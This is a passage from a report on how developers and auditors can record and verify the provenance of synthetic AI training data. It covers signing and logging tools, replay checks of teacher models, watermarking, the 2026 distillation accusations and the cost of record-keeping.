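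The simplest check is to recompute the hash. Suppose the record made in March gives shard 7's hash as b7e4, but the file now produces 48bd. (Real hashes are much longer.) The mismatch shows that the file has changed, though not who changed it. An engineer who can edit both the file and the record can replace b7e4 with 48bd, and the two will match again.

A digital signature makes that edit harder. The company's generation server holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. If the engineer changes one character, the old signature no longer matches the record, and he can't produce a new one without the private key.

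An auditor needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the record. Otherwise a forger could make a new pair of keys, sign a false record and attach the matching public key. Flowers avoided this problem by writing to DMS at its own address.

If the engineer does have the private key, he can sign the edited record, and the signature will be valid. To catch him, the company needs a log that it can't quietly rewrite. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records into one. Let $h_5$ to $h_8$ be the hashes of the four signed records, and let $\|$ mean joining two hashes end to end. Software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results together to get a single value called the root:

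$$R = H\big(H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6)\,\|\,H(h_7 \,\|\, h_8)\big)$$

The engineer's change passes all the way up:

| What the software hashes | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 7 | b7e4 | 48bd |
| Record for shard 7, which includes the shard's hash | 2c9d | f016 |
| Records for shards 5 and 6 | 6a0f | 6a0f |
| Records for shards 7 and 8 | c391 | 07fe |
| Root | e52b | 9d16 |

Suppose the auditor saved the March root, e52b. When the company presents the edited record in June, the auditor asks for proof that it was in the March log. The company must supply the hash of shard 8's record and the combined hash for shards 5 and 6. The auditor combines these with the hash of the record for shard 7, gets 9d16 instead of e52b, and knows that the record has changed. The proof needs only two extra hashes here and would need about 20 for a log of a million records, because each hash halves the number of records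 left to account for.

If nobody outside the company has the old root, the company can rebuild the whole tree and leave no trace. It could also show one log to customers and a different one to a regulator. To prevent this, outsiders can compare the roots they receive, or independent organizations can countersign each root and refuse to sign two conflicting versions.

An independent timestamp gives a record a date that the company can't choose. The company sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record itself. The signed timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but not that it is true or that the events in it happened when the company claims.

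Timestamps would have caused problems for Safe Chain's suppliers, who often wrote the paperwork after the sale. A supplier who invented a sale in 2020 could not have obtained a timestamp from August 2019 for it. If a buyer of synthetic data requires a timestamp within a day of each generation run, a vendor can still lie, but it has to decide on the lie before it knows what an auditor will ask about.

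### Current signing tools

Developers can do all of this with existing software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue this way in 2025. The software works just as well on a folder of data shards.

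Developers can sign with Sigstore, a free service that spares them from guarding a private key for years. The developer logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer signs with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public Merkle-tree log. The main registries for JavaScript and Python packages accept Sigstore-signed statements of where a package came from, but don't require them.

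Sigstore can confirm that a signer controlled an account but not that the account belongs to the right person. Whoever controlled the Gmail address on Synergy's pedigrees could have obtained a valid certificate for it. The buyer would have had to know beforehand that only an address at DMS's domain should count.

A tool called in-toto checks records across a sequence of steps. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and how the output of one becomes the input of the next. For shard 7, the plan might be to generate, filter and deliver. Whoever performs a step signs hashes of its input and output. If somebody changes the shard between generation and filtering, the hashes won't match and the check fails. The check also fails if a step required by the plan has no signed statement. It can't detect paraphrasing that a contractor does before the first recorded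 step.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with who writes the record. Its first build level requires a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people running the build. GitHub offers signed build records that can meet these levels. SLSA's designers had compiled software in mind, but the third level would suit a run that generates synthetic data. The server would record the checkpoint and settings it used, so the engineer could not enter different ones.

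This protects the company from a dishonest engineer, but it doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest company, which could alter the server. The company could load a competitor's answers from a file, label them as T's output and have the server sign the result. The hashes, signature, log entry and timestamp would all be genuine. The signature would still be useful because it ties the company to the false statement, and the company couldn't later blame someone else without admitting that it had lost control of its key. Showing that the statement is false requires other evidence, such as tests on the data or the model.

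Missing entries are a harder problem still, because a log can only preserve what someone submits. The company can reduce the problem by having its training software hash every shard it loads and refuse any without a logged record. Divilio did a similar check by hand when she compared 551 items with a single T3. But anyone who controls the training software can turn the check off, just as the Boyds could accept the shipment.

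These tools are much more widely used in ordinary software than in AI. When a developer signs its models, the signature normally covers the finished files, not how the developer generated the training data. Signed generation records for synthetic data seem to be very rare, though the software to make them has been free for years.

### Other companies' records, licences and penalties

Comparing Safe Chain's false papers with other companies' records exposed them. Gilead knew which lots it had sold to which distributors, and DMS and Drogueria Betances knew who their customers were. For synthetic data, the best source of similar records is the company that runs the teacher model as an online service. If a vendor claims that its 800,000 answers came from a particular model in March, the company running that model could check its logs for the account, model version, dates and number of requests.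 It could also sign a receipt with a hash of each batch of answers when it delivers them, so it wouldn't have to store the answers.

A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no such counterpart, and other counterparts disappear when companies close or services shut down. The pharmacy on Boulevard's T3 was a convenient seller to name because nobody could reach it, and a retired model or a dissolved data vendor would be just as convenient. A careful buyer would mark such a source as unverified even if the paperwork is complete.

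The record keeper's independence also matters. Divilio found real problems, but she worked for the people she was checking. She testified that Charles Boyd falsely told her that the lawyers had approved further business with Boulevard. In an April 2021 discussion of a company on a T3, filed by prosecutors in 2025 as *Exhibit 479*, Patrick wrote to his brother that he didn't want Divilio doing things like researching social media. A drug factory's quality control unit can refuse to release a batch, and outside bodies run Europe's repositories. An AI developer could also give its record keepers the power to block a shard and have an outside organization hold the log's roots.

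Licences were less useful than one might expect. In its slides, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP, 2025) linked complaints about counterfeit HIV drugs to licensed secondary distributors, which had sold to more than 600 pharmacies in 36 states. Even Divilio wrote in the December 2020 chat that she was "assuming" Gentek had a wholesale licence. Regulators can revoke a licence, but having one is poor evidence that a particular document is true. Sellers of synthetic data generally don't need a licence.

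The penalties were severe, though mostly for the fraud rather than the danger to patients. Introducing misbranded drugs carried a maximum of three years per count, compared with 15 for conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documents and 20 for wire fraud. The size of the financial loss raised the recommended sentences more than any other factor, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026). Prosecution was slow. Gilead told Safe Chain in October 2020 that a pedigree didn't match its records and sued in July 2021, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until June 2024.

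A vendor that lies to a customer about which model generated its data might be committing wire fraud, and the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving the AI Office misleading information. But a developer that falsifies records of data it generates and uses itself has no customer to defraud, so it may face no penalty until it repeats the false claim to a buyer, an investor or a regulator.

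## Can an outsider check which model produced the data?

A vendor can sign a record that names the wrong teacher model, and the signature will still be valid, so an outsider has to test the data to detect the false claim. Testing is easiest when the record is detailed and the outsider can run the model it names, and much harder when the model is secret or the developer denies using it.

Teacher T from the earlier example is an easy case because its generation record contains everything needed to rerun the generation. An auditor with a copy of T could do the simplest replay check by running T on the same prompt with the same seed and comparing the new answer with the original.

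### Why a rerun gives different answers

Rerunning the model named in the record often won't reproduce the data exactly, even if the record is true. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ too.

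*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B was given the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off and produced 80 different outputs. Software that fixes the order in which the model's calculations add numbers can prevent this if the auditor has the same chip and program as the vendor, but auditors rarely do. An auditor who simply compared texts would therefore accuse many honest vendors.

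### Fingerprints of internal activity

The auditor can run the recorded question and answer through T in a single pass, which shows what T would have computed at each position. This is several times faster than generating the answer again.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pass to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. While T generates an answer, software selects the 128 largest activations in its last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects the largest ones least. Storing each value and its position would normally take six bytes, so the software instead saves the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, at two bytes each. With two more bytes for decoding, each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes even for a fairly small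 model. If T's 1,200,000 answers averaged 300 tokens, all their fingerprints would fit in about 2.9 GB.

The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. The fingerprint passes if no more than 38 of its 128 values differ in rough size and the others agree closely. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 values differed. When the researchers checked one model's fingerprints against another model, nearly all the values differed. When they added a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response, at least 67 did. The method produced no false alarms and missed no changes in these tests. An undisclosed instruction to love owls would probably show up in the same way as the taco instruction.

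But Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. A vendor who used last month's version of T might therefore pass the check. Passing is good evidence that the model was T or something very close to it, but weaker evidence that it was the exact checkpoint.

A dishonest vendor could also run a competitor's answers through T, which can process text it didn't write, and save the resulting fingerprints. These would match perfectly. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, such a fingerprint shows only that T's activations are consistent with the text.

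### Tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the random choices as well. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + \tau g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor who knows the seed can work out which token T should have picked. For each token in the record, the auditor measures how far its total falls below the highest one. With a temperature of 0.8, one step might look like this:

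| Possible next token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if the record has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.16 | 0.32 |
| credit | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.48 | 0 |
| bill | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 4.08 |

T should have written "credit". Rounding can occasionally produce a small gap, but a competitor's answer would contain many large ones. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The vendor needs to store only the text and the seeds, not fingerprints.

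The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. One change they tried to detect was 4-bit quantization, which saves memory and money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. They measured detection by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and counted only results with a false-alarm rate under 1%. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of one of T's answers. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

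It did less well when the auditor had to allow for several types of chip. For the largest of the three models, it then couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Switching to a different program for running the model caused gaps about as large as one of the deliberate changes did. Without the note in T's record that older software ran on 8 March, an auditor might mistake an honest difference in shard 7 for tampering.

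A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs no seed. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and usually took up less space than TOPLOC, but it also can't show that the model wrote the text.

An auditor doesn't need to check every answer. Suppose a vendor replaced 1% of T's answers with another model's, and the auditor recognizes every replacement that comes up for checking. The chance of missing them all in a random sample of 300 is

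$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

The vendor must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check. Test questions sent with random sampling turned off are therefore weak evidence, because a vendor could recognize them, answer them with the right model, and use a cheaper one for everything else.

### After editing and filtering

Filtering that removes whole examples does little harm to the audit, because the remaining examples still have their questions and seeds and the auditor can check them one by one. The auditor learns nothing about the deleted examples from these checks. Cutting off the end of an answer is also harmless, because a model writes from left to right and the earlier tokens don't depend on the later ones.

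Changes near the beginning do more damage. If an engineer deletes T's opening sentence, every later token follows different text than it did when T generated it, and its new position no longer matches the noise from the seed. An answer that did come from T could then fail the check. If another model paraphrases the answer, there is nothing left to compare with T's choices.

The company should therefore keep T's raw output, preferably as tokens, along with a transfer record of each edit. The auditor can replay the raw output and then repeat the edits to see whether they produce the file on sale. Someone also has to keep T itself, and storing old checkpoints costs money.

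### When the model is secret

These replay checks all need the model's weights, so a customer who buys answers from a closed model can't run them. The provider could run them for the customer, but it would then be vouching for itself.

Hardware attestation is one way round this. A chipmaker builds a private key into a processor, which uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. If that software also hashes the model's weights before running them, a customer can confirm that a particular program ran a particular checkpoint without seeing either one. This makes it harder for a dishonest company to alter its server to sign false records. Attestation takes little extra computing, but the company has to turn it on before generating the data. The customer must also trust the chipmaker and whoever inspected the program. Anyone who extracts the key can sign anything with it, and the company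 under suspicion may own the machine and have plenty of time to try.

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that those weights produced a given result. But these proofs are slow to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about nine days. Another system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues multiply its times by the number of tokens and estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks.

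This may be too pessimistic, because a provider could prove a single pass over the finished answer instead of a separate one for each token. If that also took 803 seconds, proofs for all of T's answers would take

$$1{,}200{,}000 \times 803 \text{ seconds} \approx 30 \text{ years}$$

on one machine. Proofs for a random sample of 300 answers would take less than three days. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and T could be far larger than the models they were tested on, so the figures are only a rough guide.

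### Identifying a teacher without a record

Without prompts or seeds, a tester can still measure how probable the text is under each candidate model. This test takes little compute but is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its text looked about as probable as the original model's, and the performance of a probability-based detector fell to nearly chance.

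A more careful approach compares a service's answers with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. One such test uses about 100 reference answers for each prompt. It can't reliably tell a model from its 8-bit version, so it is better at identifying a model's family than its exact checkpoint.

Inferring the teacher from a student's behaviour is even harder. A student may repeat phrases that its teacher uses often, or even identify itself by the teacher's name. But the public web contains many chatbot answers, and datasets such as WildChat-1M include ChatGPT's. A model may therefore have learned to call itself ChatGPT from public data, even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

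A provider can prepare better evidence by watermarking its outputs. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and the split changes with the preceding words. The provider's software slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. A student that trains on enough of this text can learn part of the preference. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens that the student writes are green, the tester calculates

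$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose a student model writes 100,000 tokens and 51% of them are green. Then $z$ is about 6.3. If the tokens were independent, the odds against an unrelated model scoring this high would be more than a billion to one. They aren't quite independent, so a careful tester would ignore repeated phrases and run the same test on models known to be unrelated.

Unlike most statistical tests, a watermark could identify the checkpoint that produced the data, if the provider used a different key for each checkpoint. But the provider has to set up the watermark before it generates the data, and paraphrasing by another model can remove much of the signal. A watermark also can't show how the text reached the student model, which may have trained on a public dataset that somebody else collected.

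The hidden traits in Cloud and colleagues' experiments would be a poor substitute. A provider could give its model an odd preference and look for it in a rival's model, but the preference would be much less likely to pass to a model with a different base.

### TrainProVe and the problem of false accusations

*Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainProVe, a method for images that works without a record or a watermark. It is for the owner of an image generator who suspects that somebody used the generator's pictures to train a classifier, a model that labels images. The owner can send images to the classifier but sees only the labels it returns.

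In TrainProVe, the owner of an image generator uses it to make two sets of pictures, trains a classifier on one, and tests both this classifier and the suspect model on the other. The owner concludes that the suspect trained on the generator's pictures unless it is much less accurate than the classifier. The method relies on models doing best on pictures like those they trained on. But a suspect could also do well because it trained on good photographs, and the theory behind the method doesn't rule this out.

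The researchers used four image generators and trained classifiers on pictures from each, and others on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, TrainProVe was right 99.7% of the time. It caught all 256 guilty models and wrongly accused 4 of 1,024 innocent ones. The results on ImageNet-100, with larger images in 100 categories, were much worse:

| Generator's owner | Guilty models caught | Innocent models accused |
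|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 64 of 64 | 58 of 256 |
| Latent Consistency Model | 2 of 64 | 0 of 256 |
| PixArt-α | 64 of 64 | 85 of 256 |
| Stable Cascade | 59 of 64 | 64 of 256 |
| Total | 189 of 256 | 207 of 1,024 |

Overall accuracy was 78.6%, slightly below the 80% that a method would have scored by always answering "innocent". With this method, Stable Diffusion's owner would have accused 47 of the 64 models trained only on real photographs.

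False accusations are an even bigger problem when few of the suspect models trained on the owner's pictures. Suppose 10 out of 100 did. At the ImageNet-100 rates, TrainProVe would correctly flag about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 90, so only about 29% of the flagged models would have trained on the pictures. That might justify asking to see a flagged model's training records, but it would be far too weak as the only evidence in a lawsuit.

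The method also can't identify which version of a model produced the data. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion before generating the training pictures, TrainProVe still attributed 62 of the 64 classifiers trained on them to the original version. This is useful for an owner protecting a family of models, but an auditor looking for a fault in one version would learn little. Xie and colleagues leave extending the method to text for future work.

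### The distillation disputes of 2026

The most prominent real cases have relied on other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using Claude models to train their own. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

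Anthropic attributed the requests using network addresses, metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It reported that some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests themselves also pointed to training and were hard to explain as ordinary customer use. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, step by step, and others had it grade answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

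But a provider's logs record only what somebody requested. Gilead could use its sales records to show that a pedigree was false, but not to find out which patient took the tablets. Similarly, Anthropic could know which checkpoint answered each request without knowing what happened to the answers. A developer might train a model on them, use them to compare models or for help with ordinary programming, or throw them away. To show that a particular student was trained on them, Anthropic would need evidence from the student's side, such as a training entry, the shards or a watermark that survived.

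Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptical commentators accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, citing its own disputes over training data, including its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The charge may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the logs are accurate.

In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The claim concerned Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

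Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3's release. That is very little time to build a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune one on another model's answers. A dated training entry for K3 would be much better evidence than either timeline.

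In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

The advisory identifies teacher and student models by product name, which makes its claims hard to check. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But it also dates R1's release to early 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September of that year. The original R1 can't have learned from the public version of either model. DeepSeek later released updated models under similar names, and the agencies may have meant those. The accusation may still be true, but nobody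 can test it properly without knowing which checkpoints it refers to.

The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that NVIDIA names among its own generators. Training on gpt-oss-20b's answers raises different questions from training on Claude's answers, which Anthropic forbids using to train competing models without permission.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed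 distilling many Chinese models.

The ministry has a point about the last of these, since NVIDIA's published lists include models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. But anyone can download these models, and NVIDIA disclosed that it had used them. The US advisory also accepts distillation as a legitimate technique, so the dispute is mostly about permission and scale.

In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating. They defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among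 several.

Reuters also found two papers that supply evidence provider logs can't, because they identify both the teacher and student models and confirm that the training took place. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An Alibaba paper from April 2025 names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as sources of training material for smaller Qwen models. Neither paper shows that the same data went into Alibaba's commercial products.

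One proposed defence against distillation could make honest records less reliable. The US agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation. If a provider wrongly suspected a legitimate customer and altered the answers it sent them, the customer's generation record would list the correct product, prompts and date but not the alteration, because only the provider would know about it.

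## What would the records cost?

The checks on a synthetic dataset work best when the company has kept its raw answers, random seeds and old teacher model, all of which cost money to keep. Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for complete custody records. Some cost figures exist for drug tracing, a comparable project, but most are forecasts by people with a stake in the answer.

### What drug tracing cost

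US manufacturers had to fit their packaging lines with barcode printers and cameras. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *2015 Product Security Report* (2015) put the cost at $150,000 to $500,000 a line. Manufacturers expected a whole tracing system to cost a medium-sized drugmaker roughly $36 million, according to FDAnews' *Manufacturers Estimate Price Tag for Track-and-Trace* (2014).

The estimates for pharmacies differ much more. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Implementing a Pharmaceutical Serialization and Traceability System in the United States* (2014) cites a technology vendor's estimate that an independent pharmacy would pay $2,000 to set up and $2,000 a year in fees. In Providence Health Technologies' *Small Dispenser Pilot Study* (2020), 17 small pharmacies tried scanning what they received and comparing it with their suppliers' data. The study concluded that each could spend over $15,000 a year.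 The vendor's figure was the price of a service, while the pilot's also included the staff time needed to use it.

The pilot multiplied its figure by all 67,000 US dispensers to reach more than $1 billion a year. That estimate extrapolates from only 17 pharmacies, and the law doesn't require a pharmacy to verify every bottle. A hospital pilot at UCLA found a somewhat lower cost of over 17 cents a unit, according to FDA's *DSCSA Pilot Project Program Participant Results (2)*. For the 4.2 billion prescriptions that Americans fill each year, this would be about $714 million. Taylor (2020), whose company built the software for the UCLA pilot, estimated that automation could cut the cost to 13 cents and save $183 million a year in labour.

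The forecasts also depended on what people counted as new. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2013) expected one version of the bill to cost private companies more than $150 million, and the FDA $39 million over five years. The CBO called the cost of a Senate version "small", because California already had similar requirements. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US Senate Track and Trace Bill Will Not Place a Heavy Burden* (2013) reports that a consultant disagreed. AI developers could have the same argument, since many already keep some logs.

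For the EU, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2015) divides the expected costs by who pays:

| Who pays | What for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | Adapting packaging lines, with the set-up cost spread over the lines' lifetime | €51–325 million |
| Manufacturers | Setting up and running the repositories | €100–400 million |
| Wholesalers | €8 million for set-up, €25 million for scanning time and warehouse space | €33 million |
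| Pharmacies, hospitals and dispensing doctors | Scanners and software, also spread over several years | €21–75 million |
| Total | | €205–833 million |

The European Commission estimated that adapting 12,000 packaging lines would cost €0.7 billion to €3.2 billion, before spreading the cost over 10 to 15 years. It considered the lower figures more reliable because companies would look for the cheapest method. Generic drug makers, who run two thirds of the lines, expected higher costs. An article in The Medicine Maker put their cost at €0.10 a pack. With 10 billion generic packs a year, that comes to €1 billion a year, compared with the Commission's €30–210 million. *European Medicines Verification System*, by EFPIA, the trade body for brand-name companies, puts the cost of the whole system at about €0.03 a pack.

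Savings may have offset some of this spending. According to the Commission, industry estimated that replacing incompatible national codes with a single format could save up to €1 billion a year. That saving would not depend on tracing any counterfeits.

### Why the deadlines slipped

The 2013 law gave US companies ten years to start exchanging electronic records for every package. When the deadline came in November 2023, the FDA had already promised not to enforce it for a year. In October 2024 the FDA gave more time to companies that had connected their systems or could document that they had tried. Manufacturers got until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025.

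Pharmacy companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians already had until November 2026 to comply. On 6 August 2026 the FDA gave them another year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *A Refill on Relief* (2026). In its notice, the FDA sets the new date at 27 November 2027, 14 years after the law passed, and explains that it is still assessing small pharmacies.

By 2024 the barcodes were on the bottles, but much of the data wasn't arriving. *What does FDA's Small Dispenser Exemption really mean?* (Bolin, 2024), published by the pharmacy boards' association, reports that large pharmacies and health systems were receiving less than half the data files they expected, and some only 20% to 30%. Even a pharmacy with excellent software broke the rules if its suppliers sent incomplete data.

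A manufacturer can print codes on its own, but exchanging data takes two companies, and each new partner adds work. *Serialization of Prescription Drugs in the US*, Nabiyeva and Wu's summary of their MIT thesis, therefore calculates the set-up cost of information technology as the cost of storage, which grows with the number of packages, plus the cost of linking databases, which grows with the number of partners. The small specialty pharmacies in the 2020 pilot averaged 10.5 suppliers each. Of the 31 wholesalers that served the pilot's pharmacies, only five sent electronic data, and one of those sent only part of it because of the cost.

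The files that did arrive often lacked required fields, sometimes even the drug code. Some had separate fields for an entry date and a processing date but defined neither. In another pilot, a Louisiana hospital group and the wholesaler McKesson compared 1,017 lines of shipping data with the hospital's scans over 12 days in 2019. They matched 98%, leaving 23 lines for someone to investigate. They had also customized the link between their systems and would have to repeat that work for other suppliers.

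Mismatches between products and their data can delay medicine. In a pilot led by the wholesaler AmerisourceBergen, 99.8% of 558 data files went through on one leg, but only 86% of 232 did on another. Some products arrived before their data. The team warned on its closing slide that "Barcode and data issues will stop products!" The FDA gave much the same reason for its 2024 exemptions, saying that companies couldn't correct bad data without delaying shipments, including drugs in shortage.

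Europe's central repositories avoided many of these separate links but still received bad data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)274* (2024) attributes false alerts mainly to manufacturers' upload mistakes, faulty scanners and pharmacies that deactivate the same pack twice. The system's operators aim for an alert rate below 0.05%, but even at that rate, ten billion scans would produce five million alerts. Some pharmacists admitted they had stopped deactivating packs because the alerts delayed them and annoyed patients. In September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals failed to deactivate 26% of the packs they dispensed.

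### An estimate for synthetic data

Suppose a developer generates a billion examples a year, each with a 200-token prompt and an 800-token answer, at about four bytes per token. It already has 20 programs that generate data, buys more from 15 suppliers, and keeps ten retired teacher models of a trillion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter. Assume storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, running a teacher costs $2 per million tokens, and an engineer costs $6,000 a week. These are rough assumptions, and the week counts in the table are guesses.

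| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A hash for each example | 1 billion × 32 bytes = 32 GB | $10 a year |
| Prompts and answers | 1 billion × 4,000 bytes = 4 TB | $1,200 a year |
| Retired teachers | 10 × 2 TB = 20 TB | $6,000 a year |
| Replay checks on 300 examples from each of 10,000 shards | 3 million × 1,000 tokens | $6,000 a year |
| Adding records to existing programs | 20 × 4 weeks | $480,000 once |
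| Connecting suppliers | 15 × 2 weeks | $180,000 once |
| One full-time record keeper | 50 weeks | $300,000 a year |

Storage and computing would cost about $13,000, and staff time in the first year about $960,000. Even if the guesses about staff time are three times too high, staff time would still make up about 96% of the total. The identifiers add very little to the cost, although they seem central to the system.

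Generating the data would cost $2 million at the same prices, so the records would add almost 50% in the first year and about 16% in later years. That is a substantial overhead, but most of it doesn't grow with the amount of data. If each example were instead a 100,000-token transcript of a model carrying out a long task, generating a billion of them would cost $200 million. Storing the transcripts would cost $120,000 a year and the replay checks $600,000, so the records would add less than 1% in the first year.

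Some optional evidence is also cheap to store. Ong and colleagues' activation fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 6.5 TB for these answers. That is more than the text takes, but storing it would cost only about $1,900 a year. Saving 20 versions of a trillion-parameter model during a reinforcement-learning run would take 40 TB and cost $12,000 a year.

Saving a teacher's complete probabilities would be a mistake, because it is far cheaper to keep the teacher and let an auditor recompute a few of them. With 150,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each probability, the probabilities take up 300,000 bytes for every token of an answer. For the billion answers, they would fill 240,000 TB and cost $72 million a year to store.

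The price of replay checks doesn't include the work of getting an old model running again. The developer may have replaced the chips and software that the teacher needed, and the engineer who understood the set-up may have left. A few days of an engineer's time would cost about as much as the replay. Adding records to an old program is similarly difficult, because somebody must first work out what the program does. Coding tools can help with the programming, but they can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why a filter dropped a third of the answers in March.

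### Confidentiality is a cost too

A good generation record includes the prompts, the filters, the share of answers the filters rejected, and the mixture of teacher models, which together are close to a recipe. A competitor could save months of experiments by reading it. The record also reveals business relationships, such as a developer's dependence on a rival's model. If the prompts came from customers, the record may contain personal information that the company would otherwise have deleted.

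A developer may worry, less respectably, that its records will be used against it. If a provider forbids customers to train competing models on its answers, a complete record would be the best evidence that a customer did so. A developer without records can claim not to know where its training data came from. Voluntary record-keeping therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage in court, unless regulators or buyers treat missing records as a fault in themselves.

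Even if a developer publishes only hashes, a competitor who suspects that a teacher used a particular system prompt can hash the suspected wording and compare the result with the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and giving that number only to auditors.

Under US drug law, companies keep their own detailed records, and their systems must protect trade secrets when another company asks for a drug's history. AI developers could similarly keep their own records, publish the root of the log, and let an auditor read the details on site. The auditor would report whether the records support a claim, but would not disclose the training recipe. This is the cheapest arrangement, but the developer might delete the records, go bankrupt, or find reasons to delay the auditor.

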